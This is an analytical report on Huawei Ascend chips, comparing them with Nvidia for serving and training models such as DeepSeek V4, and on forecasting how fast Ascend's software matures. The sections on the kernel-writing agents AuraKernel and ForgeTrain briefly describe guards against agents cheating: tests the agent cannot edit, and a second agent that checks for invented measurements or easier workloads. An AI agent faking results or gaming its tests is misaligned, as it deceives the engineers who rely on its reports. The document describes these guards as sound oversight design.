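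Serving also suits Chinese chips because much of the work depends on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch all the active parameters. DeepSeek's current light model, V4.1 Flash, activates about 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters when it writes, according to 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*, an article from Tencent's technology news outlet. At one byte per parameter, that is 16 gigabytes per token. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so the fetching takes 4 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.03 milliseconds at the chip's rated speed. (One card cannot hold the whole model, but the proportion is the same when many cards share the work.)

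Operators reduce the waste by batching, which means fetching the parameters once and using them for many users' tokens. Batching makes arithmetic speed matter more, but memory bandwidth often remains the limit. When it does, Huawei benefits, because its chips are further behind Nvidia's in arithmetic speed than in memory bandwidth. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham put Nvidia's GB300 at about twice the memory bandwidth of Huawei's 950DT and about five times its arithmetic speed.

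### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Serving has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the prompt. It can handle thousands of tokens at once, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic each time it fetches the parameters, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth is usually the limit.

Huawei sells a version of the Ascend 950 for each stage, with the same processor design but different memory. The specifications below come from Lockwood's notes on Ascend, which cite Huawei's white paper. The last two rows apply them to V4.1 Flash, which activates about 8 billion parameters when reading and 16 billion when writing.

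| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Prefill and recommendation | Decode and training |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 1,400–1,600 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit operations per second, fastest version | 919 trillion | 1,034 trillion |
| Minimum time to read 10,000 tokens | 0.17 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| Minimum time to write 500 tokens for one user | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

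These are lower limits, since they leave out attention and assume that the chip reaches its rated speed. The 950PR is almost as fast as the 950DT at reading a prompt but takes two and a half times as long to write the answer. An operator can save money by using the cheaper 950PR for prefill, but a fleet of 950PRs alone would be slow at long answers. If a claim refers only to "Ascend 950", readers can't tell which chip did which job. The difference also affects supply, because the 950DT needs the faster memory.

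### Which measures to ask for

The most useful single figure is the number of tokens per second each chip produces at a stated response speed, which is the number of tokens per second each user receives. Raising one lowers the other, because larger batches increase a chip's total output but make each user wait longer for the next token. In one test setup in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which report the chip research firm's public benchmark, raising the response speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. A press release could quote either output figure as the chip's performance.

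A comparison can also reverse when the required response speed changes. SemiAnalysis tested the Chinese model GLM-5.1 on two Nvidia systems, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. One used GB300 chips with conventional serving software. The other used older B200 chips with TileRT, software that handles one request at a time. The GB300 system processed about 240 tokens per second per chip when each user received 154 tokens per second, while the TileRT system processed 160 per chip when each user received 340. For a service that needs 150 tokens per second for each user, the GB300 system is therefore the better choice, because it processes about 50% more tokens per chip. For a service that needs 200, only the TileRT system is fast enough, because the GB300 system's fastest recorded result was 181.

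The same thing can happen in a comparison of Ascend with Nvidia, so an analyst needs the rest of the test conditions as well:

- **The model and number format.** A model with fewer active parameters needs less work per token, and 4-bit numbers take half the memory of 8-bit ones.
- **The lengths of the prompt and answer.** Long prompts reward arithmetic speed, and long answers reward memory bandwidth.
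- **The share of the prompt that came from a cache.** An operator can store the results of reading a text and reuse them when the same text comes back, for example in the next turn of a conversation.
- **The use of speculative decoding.** A small, fast model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. The gain depends on how many drafts the main model accepts, which varies with the text.
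- **The date and software version.** On Nvidia's B200, Shan and colleagues measured a gain of about 1.7 times in six weeks from software alone.

Cost and energy per token also matter, and they need to be measured under the same conditions. Shan and colleagues report that the GB300 costs $0.156 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second for each user, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. For the B200 at the same response speed, they report nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt, including the data centre's overheads, or about 2 joules per token. Anyone with a similar Ascend system could run the same test and compare the results.

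No such comparison was available for Ascend when Shan and colleagues wrote in June, but they said they planned to test it against Nvidia's H200 and B200 with the same benchmark. They also said Huawei reports speculative decoding fairly. Huawei publishes the time for each decoding step and lets customers calculate their own speed from the number of tokens their text yields per step, so an easy test text doesn't inflate the published figure.

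### What DeepSeek has published about Ascend

DeepSeek's serving software, DeepInfer, provides the strongest public evidence. DeepSeek first released it on 20 October 2026 with support for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's Ascend 950, but all the performance benchmarks published then were run on Nvidia hardware (Riley, *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*, 2026). On 1 December, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend, along with two hours of operating data (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

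| Measure | DeepSeek's announcement of 1 December |
|---|---|
| Model and chip | V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950DT |
| Average prompt | About 98,000 tokens, mostly cached |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds |
| Response speed | About 138 tokens per second |
| Output per chip | Not stated |
| Cost and energy per token | Not stated |
| Revenue at off-peak prices | 118 yuan ($17.60) per card-hour |

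The response speed is good, and few users could read that fast. The short wait for the first token is weaker evidence of the chip's efficiency. Reading 98,000 new tokens with 8 billion active parameters takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, so an eight-card server would need to reach almost 70% of its rated speed to finish in 277 milliseconds. If 97% of the prompt came from the cache, the server would have only about 3,000 tokens left to read. The result therefore depends heavily on DeepSeek's cache. According to 卜's *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*, DeepSeek keeps cached text from AI agents for three days and from chatbot conversations for seven, using about 100 pebibytes of storage.

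DeepSeek says this service's latency and economy are among the best in the world, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* that DeepSeek's announcement also included an unnamed competing system with a median wait of 205 milliseconds. The comparison shows little about Ascend unless that system's hardware, load and cache rate are known.

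The announcement says that Ascend already carries large-scale user traffic for V4.1 Flash, but doesn't give the share. Shan and colleagues also wrote that Huawei chips had served part of DeepSeek's official API since V4's release in April. Together with the published code, this is good evidence that Ascend works in a large commercial service, but weak evidence about how many chips the service needs.

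### Why revenue is a weak measure

The revenue figure depends on DeepSeek's prices as well as each chip's output. If DeepSeek doubled its prices and traffic stayed the same, each card would bring in 236 yuan an hour for the same work. The figure also leaves out costs, including chip purchases, electricity and storage. 腾讯科技 points out that DeepSeek's October figure of $38 in revenue per GPU-hour was theoretical, calculated from tokens and list prices. DeepSeek did not say how much of the traffic came from paying customers.

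The cache makes revenue even harder to interpret, because DeepSeek charges a low price for cached tokens even though they need almost no computation. An investment researcher known as Zephyr estimated DeepSeek's margins by assuming that 97% of tokens were cached input, 2% were new input and 1% were output, according to 龙 in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*. Zephyr combined these shares with DeepSeek's published peak rates of 80,000 tokens per second per card for reading and 16,000 for writing.

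The same assumptions show how much the token count depends on the cache:

| | 97% cached, 2% new, 1% output | 94% cached, 5% new, 1% output |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, per card per second | 1.14 million | 0.80 million |
| Tokens that the card has to compute | 34,000 | 48,000 |

Both columns use the same card and software. With the smaller cached share, the card handles 30% fewer tokens by the first count and 40% more by the second. A company that reports total tokens can therefore appear to have become more efficient because its customers send more repeated text.

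Dividing October's $38 by December's $17.60 does not reliably show how many Ascend chips match one Nvidia chip, because DeepSeek did not fully disclose the hardware behind the October figure, and the traffic and cache rates may have differed. The resulting ratio of 2.2 Ascend chips to one Nvidia chip would be a strong result for Huawei. If DeepSeek confirmed the chips and published the token mix for both periods, an analyst could work back from revenue to output per chip and compare the two chips properly.

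### How many Ascend chips replace one Nvidia chip

Without a direct test, analysts rely on estimates. Cunningham modeled both systems and estimated that one GB300 has about 2.9 to 3.3 times the serving output of one Ascend 950DT at an acceptable response speed, across V4 Flash, V4 Pro and LongCat-2.0. The estimate relies on specifications and assumptions about software, so the real gap could be smaller or larger if Huawei's software performs better or worse than assumed.

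In the leaked transcript of his meeting with investors, Liang Wenfeng reportedly equates DeepSeek's roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators with about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips, a ratio of four to one. Nobody has confirmed that the transcript is authentic. The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, published a translation of selected answers and says that its source was unofficial and that Liang had not confirmed it. Its selection omits the passage about 16,000 chips, which Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report. Bloomberg is also cited as reporting that DeepSeek paused a further funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. That makes it more likely that a real meeting leaked, but it doesn't verify any number in the transcript.

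Cunningham estimates that serving takes three to five Ascend chips for each GB300, and considers four to one a reasonable ratio for planning. Measured performance can partly check this. In SemiAnalysis's benchmark, a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. Cunningham expects 16,000 Ascend chips running V4 Pro to process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion a day after downtime and uneven demand, or 190 to 300 million per chip. At those rates, it takes 3.7 to 5.7 Ascend chips to match one GB300. The benchmark's conditions favoured Nvidia, so a fair test would probably give a lower ratio.

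An analyst can therefore use a range of three to five for serving on the 950DT, with four as a central value, whether or not the transcript is genuine. The range does not apply to training, where the GB300 is eight to ten times ahead in Cunningham's model.

The comparison looks very different on energy. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, while the older Ascend 910C uses about three times as much as the 950DT. If that is right, a company with plenty of chips but limited electricity would lose little by choosing the 950DT. The chip ratio matters more for a country that is short of chips.

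### What an outside user found

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes a much harder experience. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, ran two systems on a single machine with 16 Ascend 910 accelerators. Yu used the 0.13 series of vLLM-Ascend, the plug-in that connects the open-source serving engine vLLM to Huawei's chips, but does not give a version number for CANN. The first system used a compressed version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to grade the answers of twenty other models, with tens of thousands of prompts for each. The second combined V4-Flash with an image-reading component to answer questions about pictures.

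Yu had to make twelve changes to the plug-in's source code. Many fixed faults in combinations of features that Huawei's reference setup had never used, such as image input on a model split into successive stages across chips. One fault in that arrangement corrupted the output without causing a crash. Other faults appeared only when real requests arrived, after the system had started normally.

Yu also turned off features that should have made the image system faster, including one that combines communication between experts with their calculations, because they did not work with image input. Speculative decoding was so unstable that the safest setup of the grading system left it out. Under sustained load, the chips sometimes reported memory-address errors and the service stopped. A separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it if needed.

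Performance was also poor. The grading system's total output peaked at about four simultaneous requests. At six, total output had fallen and dozens of requests were waiting. Yu attributes this to Huawei's kernel library and scheduling, which made less use of batching than CUDA does for these models.

Both systems eventually worked. The image system matched or exceeded its reference scores on two standard tests, which is evidence that the calculations were right. Yu concludes that engineering work adds more to the cost of using the platform than the price of the hardware does.

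The study has limits, most of which Yu acknowledges. It covers one machine and one line of software, with models chosen from the hardest cases, and the speed measurements are rough. Yu did not run the same workloads on Nvidia chips under controlled conditions. Later software versions have probably fixed some of the faults. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, documentation from the software vendor Alauda, describes a similar setup with the same model on 16 Ascend 910B3 cards, using a nightly development build of vLLM-Ascend. Alauda tested it with 8, 16 and 32 simultaneous requests, which suggests that Yu's limit of four is not a fixed property of the chips. However, a vendor's test doesn't show how often a service fails over weeks of use.

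Nvidia's software has faults too. Shan and colleagues found that its TensorRT-LLM engine produced corrupted output for DeepSeek's V4 Pro for more than a week after the model's release, because Nvidia's engineers had removed a check instead of adding support for the model's size. But Nvidia's users could switch to the open-source engines vLLM or SGLang, which both worked on the first day, while Yu had no comparable fallback on Ascend.

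### Expert labs and ordinary users

DeepSeek's success and Yu's difficulties are compatible because they used different hardware and software. DeepSeek served a model of its own design on new Ascend 950DT chips, using its own serving software. According to Faisal, Huawei gave it deep technical support and the two companies built a 128-card system together. Yu used older chips and a general-purpose plug-in. The newer hardware may account for part of the difference, so comparing the two cases doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

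Expertise matters, though. A lab like DeepSeek can replace a slow kernel or design its next model to avoid an operation that Ascend handles badly. It also serves a few models to a very large number of users, so months of tuning are worthwhile. A hospital or a small software company may serve several models to a few hundred people, and cannot justify a team of kernel programmers for each one.

By publishing DeepInfer, DeepSeek lets others reuse some of its work. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes an industry analyst who expects DeepInfer to greatly cut costs for small and medium-sized teams. That is plausible for a team that wants to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950 chips, but DeepInfer supported no other model when it was released in October. DeepSeek also left out its cache management and load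 balancing, which depend on its internal systems, and operators must set up the split between prefill and decode themselves. The smallest setup that DeepSeek calls efficient has 64 chips for prefill and another 64 for decode, eight times as many as Yu had in total.

Most other users depend on the vLLM plug-in. At an event in December, a Huawei engineer said the plug-in lets new models run on Ascend with "ready-to-use" performance (Chi and Xu 2026, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*). This may be true of popular models in standard setups, which Huawei prepares for in advance. Shan and colleagues found that Huawei and Nvidia were the only chip makers with working support for V4 on the day of its release. Yu's experience shows that this preparation can quickly prove inadequate when a user changes the model or combines features in a new way.

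A software stack is mature if a lab can use it to train and serve large models reliably, at utilisation close to Nvidia's, without the chip maker's engineers on site. DeepSeek's service is strong evidence of reliable serving, but its announcement gives no utilisation figure and Huawei's engineers helped. The best evidence that the software works for ordinary users would come from a company that serves a model it did not design on Ascend chips, without Huawei's staff, and publishes its output per chip, response speed and failure rate over several months.

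Analysts estimating China's compute can reasonably assume that serving models on Ascend is workable for the largest labs, since these labs run many of the country's chips and can do this engineering. They should give more weight to experiences like Yu's when estimating how easily Chinese companies in general could leave Nvidia.

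## How to forecast the pace at which the software matures

A forecast needs a quantity that outsiders can measure more than once. For training, the best candidate is the utilisation that a capable team reaches on a new large model, along with the time it takes to get there. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) is the most detailed public record of such an improvement. It reports that engineers raised the utilisation of Ascend 910C chips from 11.67% to 34.22% when training DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

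### How one team nearly tripled its utilisation

This is the project that Feng reported in June. The team used a cluster of at least 1,000 chips to train all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro further on material from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. This kind of post-training uses the same calculations as pre-training, so the utilisation figure is a fair guide to both, but a poor guide to reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference.

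The engineers began with the open-source recipe for training V4-Pro on Ascend and measured where the time went. Communication between chips took 52.2% of the devices' busy time. Matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic the model needs, took about a third of the rest, or a sixth of the total. Even at full rated speed, a chip that spends a sixth of its time on them reaches only about 16% utilisation, so a starting figure near 12% is unsurprising.

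| Where the time went | Share before tuning | Main cause | What software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining partial results within layers and across copies of the model | 25% of device time | Each die has only 64 gigabytes of memory, so a layer has to span several dies | Split layers less and keep some data in the host computer's memory |
| Passing results from one group of layers to the next | 19% of device time | Some groups finish later than others | Balance and interleave the work |
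| Sending tokens to their experts | 8% of device time | The model's design | Do other work during the transfer |
| Sparse attention | About 25% of computing time | Irregular access to memory | Fetch shared data once |
| Conversions, copies and other small operations | About 40% of computing time | The framework breaks simple formulas into many kernels | Merge the kernels |

The first improvement was to parallelism, the way the chips share the model. A simple arrangement splits each layer across four dies, which must keep combining their partial results. The engineers split the attention layers across only two dies and stopped splitting individual experts. They also gave each device several small groups of layers instead of one large group, so the devices spent less time waiting for one another.

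Next, the engineers worked on coordination between the accelerators and the ordinary processors (CPUs) that control them. Training requires several extra numbers for every parameter to track how it has been changing. The engineers stored these numbers in the CPUs' memory and fetched each portion while the accelerator was updating the previous one. This freed accelerator memory for larger batches of text.

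The last improvement was to the kernels. The profile of one training step contained 206,503 kernel launches, 58% of which finished in under 20 microseconds. Many only copied numbers or converted them to another format. The engineers merged chains of these kernels, which made seven parts of the model 1.9 to 8.9 times faster.

The timings give a rough estimate of how much each improvement contributed. The merged kernels and faster attention kernels saved about 8 seconds per training step. The finished step took 27 seconds, according to 快科技's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026), a news report on the project. Without the kernel work, it would have taken about 35 seconds, at a utilisation of about 26%. Parallelism and coordination would then account for the rise from 12% to 26%, and the kernel work for the rise from 26% to 34%. This assumes that both sources describe steps of the same size.

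### Why sparse attention ran badly

DeepSeek designed V4 to do less arithmetic on long texts by using sparse attention, in which each token draws on only a selection of the earlier text. Much of this saving disappeared on Ascend. One kernel, which computes the backward pass of sparse attention during training, took 16.9% of all computing time, more than ordinary matrix multiplication. The chip's vector arithmetic units were active for only about 10% of that time. Most of the rest went to identifying the needed pieces of text and moving them between the chip's memories.

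Part of this was bad software. Neighbouring tokens almost always select the same pieces of text, but the original kernel fetched them again for every token. A new version handles several tokens together and is 1.21 to 1.24 times faster. The model's design causes the irregular access, and the 910C is built for large, regular blocks of numbers, so a faster kernel can only reduce the mismatch.

Hardware limits even regular work. In V4-Pro's ordinary matrix multiplications, the multiplying units were active 52.5% of the time because the chip could not load numbers fast enough. Choosing better tile sizes cut the time for a common matrix multiplication by 6.55%, which is useful but small compared with the idle time. Memory capacity is another hardware limit. If each die had more memory, engineers could split the model less, and the chips would have less to communicate. A shortage of high-bandwidth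 memory can therefore reduce the chips' utilisation as well as their number.

### A ceiling for the forecast

Another improvement of the same size would take V4-Pro's utilisation past 100%, so a forecast needs a ceiling, and results on Nvidia's chips suggest where to set it. *ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same one-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's H100 and on a Huawei Ascend 910. With established training frameworks, utilisation was 48.5% on the H100 and 40.2% on the Ascend. For a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, utilisation on the H100 was only 23.5%.

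These were small models on two to eight devices, so the figures do not transfer directly to a large cluster. They suggest that 34% on a 1.6-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model is already respectable. A ceiling of 40% to 50% for large runs on Ascend is a reasonable assumption. If the ceiling is 45%, a team at 34% can gain another factor of 1.3 from software.

The best results on Ascend have also risen slowly. Huawei's engineers had already reached about 30% with Pangu Ultra. The Shenzhen team started at 12% with a new and unusual model and tuned it to 34%, slightly above the earlier best, so its result does not show that Ascend software as a whole improved by that much. The speed of tuning may have changed more than the best result. According to 快科技, the team needed one month to get stable training at more than 30%. An analyst should therefore forecast a new model's starting point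 and speed of improvement separately from the highest level it can reach.

A simple formula combines them:

utilisation after *t* months = ceiling − (ceiling − start) × 2^(−t/h)

Here *h* is the time in which tuning closes half of the remaining gap. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab starts at 12%, the ceiling is 45% and *h* is three months. The lab reaches about 28% after three months, 37% after six and 43% after a year, and averages 34% over the year. If *h* falls to one month with the same ceiling, the average rises to 41%. Faster tuning can therefore matter even when the best achievable result barely improves.

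### Labs that find faults, and a chip maker that fixes them

Huawei's software matures faster when demanding customers use it. When a lab runs a model that Huawei's engineers have never tested, something may fail or run slowly. Huawei then changes the firmware, a kernel or the communication library, and later customers get the improvement without repeating the work. China Telecom's problem with power-saving mode is a fault of this kind, and would have been hard to find on a small test machine.

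*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a trade between the two companies. Huawei has no frontier lab to prove its chips, while DeepSeek has the models but cannot buy the compute it needs. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its tools, including its libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and expert communication. Other labs, including DeepSeek's competitors, can use them too.

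Shan and Patel already consider Huawei's ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Their forecast is plausible for DeepSeek but is weaker evidence about ordinary users such as Yu, because DeepSeek fixes the operations its own models use.

The supply of chips also limits how quickly this exchange can work. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it warned that throughput would suffer until Ascend 950PR systems shipped in quantity in the second half of the year (Chow and Chen, *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*). Labs need the chips to find faults in them, so export controls on memory and equipment may also slow the software by reducing the number of Ascend chips in use.

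Some reported gains come from adapting the model to the chip, as with Xing4.1, so they do not measure the software's progress. MiniMax, a Chinese lab that works with Huawei, said its M4 model had become 55 times more efficient in two months, according to Chi and Xu. Much of that gain came from redesigning the model, including a form of sparse attention that uses about 0.2% of the data.

### CANN Next and open code

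Ascend chips have been hard to program partly because they work differently from GPUs. A CUDA programmer writes instructions for one thread, and the GPU runs thousands of threads on different data. On the 910C, the programmer writes instructions for whole blocks of numbers and plans how each block moves between the chip's memories. A complete Ascend kernel also needs a second program, on the host CPU, to decide how to divide the work.

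CANN Next, the version of Huawei's software for the Ascend 950 generation, adds a programming model that resembles CUDA's. According to the technology site Wccftech, this helped attract Chinese technology companies to the 950PR, after earlier attempts to replace CUDA had made little progress. Programmers who know CUDA need less retraining and have to redesign less of their kernels. The new model may help most with irregular operations such as sparse attention, which are hard to express as large blocks.

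Similar code still needs tuning for a different chip. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the engineering hours and resulting speeds when the same kernels are ported to CANN Next and to the older programming model.

Huawei also announced in August 2025 that it would make CANN open source. With access to the code, an outside team can investigate faults deep in the stack without waiting for Huawei, and can share its fixes with everyone. The poor batching in Yu's tests apparently came from such a fault. The Shenzhen team plans to release its optimised kernels separately.

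Opening the code does not guarantee that outsiders will improve it, because Huawei must also review their changes, test them on several chips and keep them working in later versions. The share of accepted changes that come from outside Huawei would be a better measure of progress than the number of downloads.

### AI agents that write kernels

All this work depends on people who can program Ascend well, and they are scarce. AI agents may relieve that shortage. The Shenzhen team built AuraKernel, an agent meant to speed up kernels that already work.

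AuraKernel begins with a mathematical model of the chip. A well-designed kernel loads data, calculates and stores results at the same time, so the slowest of these activities sets its speed:

kernel time ≈ max(loading, arithmetic, storing, control)

A solver looks for the tile sizes that minimize this maximum within the chip's memory limits. It also identifies which activity limits the kernel's speed, so the agent does not waste effort speeding up something else.

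A language model agent then proposes changes to the code. The system compiles each version, runs it on a real Ascend chip and checks the results with an accuracy test that the agent cannot edit. The system accepts only versions that are correct and at least 2% faster. When an approach stops working, the agent returns to an earlier version and tries another. It stores successful changes for use on later kernels.

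| Operation on Ascend 910C | Speed-up from AuraKernel |
|---|---|
| Sparse attention, forward | 1.09–1.23 times |
| Sparse attention, backward | 1.21–1.24 times |
| Gradient of the part that selects text for sparse attention | 1.16–1.21 times |
| Normalisation, forward | 11.9 times |
| Normalisation, backward | 3.4 times |
| Average over 14 operations of the normalisation type and similar | 2.06 times |

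The largest speedups came from kernels that were poorly optimised to begin with. The original normalisation kernel, for example, processed parts of the data one after another and left the arithmetic units idle. Kernels already close to the limit of the chip's memory bandwidth gained only a few per cent.

The effect on a whole training run is smaller still. The backward kernel for sparse attention took 16.9% of computing time, so making it 1.24 times faster saves about 3% of that time. Communication took as long as all the computing, so the saving is less than 2% of the run's original time. An analyst who reads that an agent made a kernel ten times faster should ask what share of the run's time that kernel took.

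### AI agents that write whole training frameworks

He and colleagues went further with ForgeTrain, which has agents write entire training frameworks. General frameworks such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM support many models and chips, so they carry settings and layers of code that a given run does not need. ForgeTrain instead starts from an empty repository and builds a framework for one combination of model and chip.

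The agent first records the intermediate results of a training run with the trusted version of an existing framework, and its own code must match them to the last bit. It may rearrange the calculations for speed, which changes the rounding, only after it has achieved this match. Each later version must raise utilisation while maintaining the quality of training. The agent cannot edit the tests, and a second agent looks for cheating, such as invented measurements or an easier workload.

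| Model and chip | Established framework | ForgeTrain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B on H100 | 48.5% | 50.8% | 4.7% |
| MiniCPM5-1B on Ascend 910 | 40.2% | 46.4% | 15.5% |
| MiniCPM5-130M on Ascend 910 | 23.0% | 30.6% | 33.2% |
| MiniCPM5-16B-A3B on H100 | 23.5% | 27.6% | 17.7% |

On Ascend, the agents overtook the established framework after three to five rounds of accepted changes, compared with roughly 12 to 20 on the H100. A separate experiment used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as the agent for the 130-million-parameter model and reached 24.9%, compared with 23.0% for the usual software. That gain is smaller, but it shows that Chinese labs can use this method without an American model.

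He and colleagues also tested whether the faster code trained models properly. They ran the last 48,000 training steps of the one-billion-parameter model on 32 Ascend devices, once with ForgeTrain's framework and once with Huawei's MindSpeed. The final losses were almost identical, at 1.3227 and 1.3226, and the average scores on eight tests were close, at 38.2 and 38.9, although ForgeTrain's model was more than four points worse on two of the tests. These results are good evidence against a serious fault, but they cannot rule out a problem that appears only on thousands of chips, where most of the difficulties of large training runs occur.

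### Whether AI tools help Nvidia as much

ForgeTrain tuned one model on both chips, and the relative gain was about three times as large on Ascend, probably because Nvidia's engineers had already found most of the easy improvements. The tuning raised Ascend's utilisation from 83% of the H100's to 91%. The agents still gained 17.7% on the H100 for the mixture-of-experts model, so Nvidia's software also has room to improve on less standard work.

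AI agents should at first be better at writing kernels for Nvidia's CUDA than for Ascend, because the models have more CUDA material to learn from. The Shenzhen team points out that CUDA has a large public stock of code and research on kernels, while Ascend has an uncommon design and little public code. AuraKernel stores successful changes to build up the missing experience, and each kernel that a lab publishes adds to the material for later models.

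In the leaked transcript of DeepSeek's meeting with investors, Liang Wenfeng reportedly argues that new tools are breaking CUDA's barrier. On this view, CUDA's strength lies in its tuned kernels, which took people many years to write. If agents and simpler programming languages can produce equivalent kernels in days, CUDA's kernels give customers much less reason to stay. Liang had a reason to persuade investors of this, since DeepSeek cannot buy enough Nvidia chips.

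ForgeTrain offers some independent support. Its agents wrote H100 kernels for matrix multiplication that roughly matched Nvidia's library, and an attention kernel whose backward pass beat every established version in the comparison. So agents can already reproduce some of the most valuable parts of CUDA's kernel collection. But they did this on Nvidia's hardware, with Nvidia's well-tested tools for compiling and measuring code. Nobody has published an equally broad result for Ascend. The barrier also includes debugging tools, trained staff and confidence that a long training run will finish, which faster kernels do little to improve.

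### What slows the climb

Moving to Ascend is still slow and expensive for labs. In August the South China Morning Post quoted one researcher's estimate that moving an established operation adds at least 50% to a project's time and cost, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026). By that estimate, a project that takes eight months on Nvidia chips would take at least twelve on Ascend.

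One person's estimate cannot describe every lab. It also combines one-off work, such as rewriting kernels, with slower debugging and unstable runs, which will burden every project until Huawei improves the software. An analyst can use 50% as a rough figure for a lab moving for the first time in mid-2026, and should lower it for labs that have already moved. Comparing it with a similar estimate made in 2027 would show how much AI tools have helped.

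New chips also delay the software's maturity. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei plans roughly one generation a year and presented a faster schedule in September. Each design changes the memory, the number formats or the arithmetic units, so engineers must tune their kernels again. In the earlier example, where tuning closes half of the gap every three months, a lab that starts again at 12% each year averages 34%. If it kept each chip for two years, it would average 39%. In practice some code carries over, so the lab would start higher, but a faster chip schedule still leaves less time to benefit from mature software.

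Chips within one generation also differ. Shan and Patel found that the Ascend 950 comes in many variants, with different numbers of working cores and amounts of memory, because only some of the chips and memory Huawei gets meet the full specification. The 950PR they tested had 28 of the full design's 36 matrix cores. A kernel that divides its work evenly among 36 cores may leave some cores idle on a chip with 28, so engineers have more versions to tune and test.

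Nvidia's software improves during the same period. In April 2026, a GB300 running V4-Pro produced about 2,200 tokens per second while serving each user at roughly 50 tokens per second. By June, it produced about 11,200, according to a PyTorch blog post. If Ascend's output had doubled in those two months, Huawei could have announced a large improvement even though it had fallen further behind Nvidia.

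The size of an improvement can also mislead when the starting point is low. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports that AMD's MI355X, another chip that does not use CUDA, increased its output on V4-Pro by a factor of 110.5 in 26 days. Output rose from 20.4 tokens per second per chip, when the model barely worked, to 2,256. This is encouraging for Huawei because it shows how fast developers can improve software outside CUDA, but most of the multiple comes from the low starting point. Forecasts should track Ascend's performance as a share of Nvidia's on the same model and date.

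A reasonable forecast for expert labs at the end of 2027 is 35% to 45% utilisation on large models that they have tuned for several months. New designs will probably still start well below that. Utilisation could rise faster than this, mainly because of AI tools, or more slowly, mainly because of frequent changes of chip. These gains affect national totals only to the extent that other labs achieve them too.

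### Signs that the software has matured

Support for a new model on the day of its release is the easiest sign of mature software to observe. Huawei announced such support for DeepSeek's V4. LMSYS (2026), which develops the open-source serving engine SGLang, listed NPUs, the type of chip to which Ascend belongs, among the hardware SGLang supported that day. Early support is weaker evidence when the lab worked with Huawei before the release, as DeepSeek did. A better test is to measure how fast a model from a lab with no such arrangement runs on Ascend chips on the day of its release and again a month later.

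Huawei wants Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). An analyst could measure progress towards this goal by counting how many of the 50 most-used open models run on Ascend without code changes. The count should include image and video models, since Yu's experience suggests problems are common outside the standard text models.

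Large training runs without Huawei's staff would be more informative. The Shenzhen project does not qualify because 快科技 lists Huawei's technical services division among the participants, even though it calls the project the first of its kind by a third party. ForgeTrain comes closer because it is the work of universities and the Chinese AI company ModelBest, but it used at most 32 Ascend devices for training. A similar report on a run with several thousand chips, including a log of failures and requests for help, would be strong evidence that customers can manage without Huawei's help.

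Using Ascend for earlier stages of training also suggests growing confidence. In June, Shen found that more Chinese labs were experimenting with Ascend at these stages. Repeated use would be stronger evidence than a first experiment, because a lab that returns to Ascend for its next model has already experienced the problems and judged them acceptable.

The strongest sign that the software has matured would be labs choosing Ascend when they could have Nvidia chips. Such choices are hard to find inside China, where Nvidia's supply is uncertain and the government favours domestic products. Foreign customers offer a better test because many of them could rent Nvidia chips instead. Huawei's cloud division opened its Ascend 950 service to them on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026), so they can try the chips without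 buying any.

Even an order from abroad may be weak evidence about Ascend's software. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reported in September that Malaysia was considering the 910C for a national AI cloud worth about $494 million, but had not yet chosen a supplier. The project is meant to keep national data under domestic control, and Malaysia is now among the countries for which advanced American chips need a licence. Its government might therefore accept worse software for a more secure supply. It would be much better evidence if a private company that could buy either Ascend or American chips at known prices tested its own models on both and then renewed its Ascend contract.

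## How to turn chip counts into effective compute

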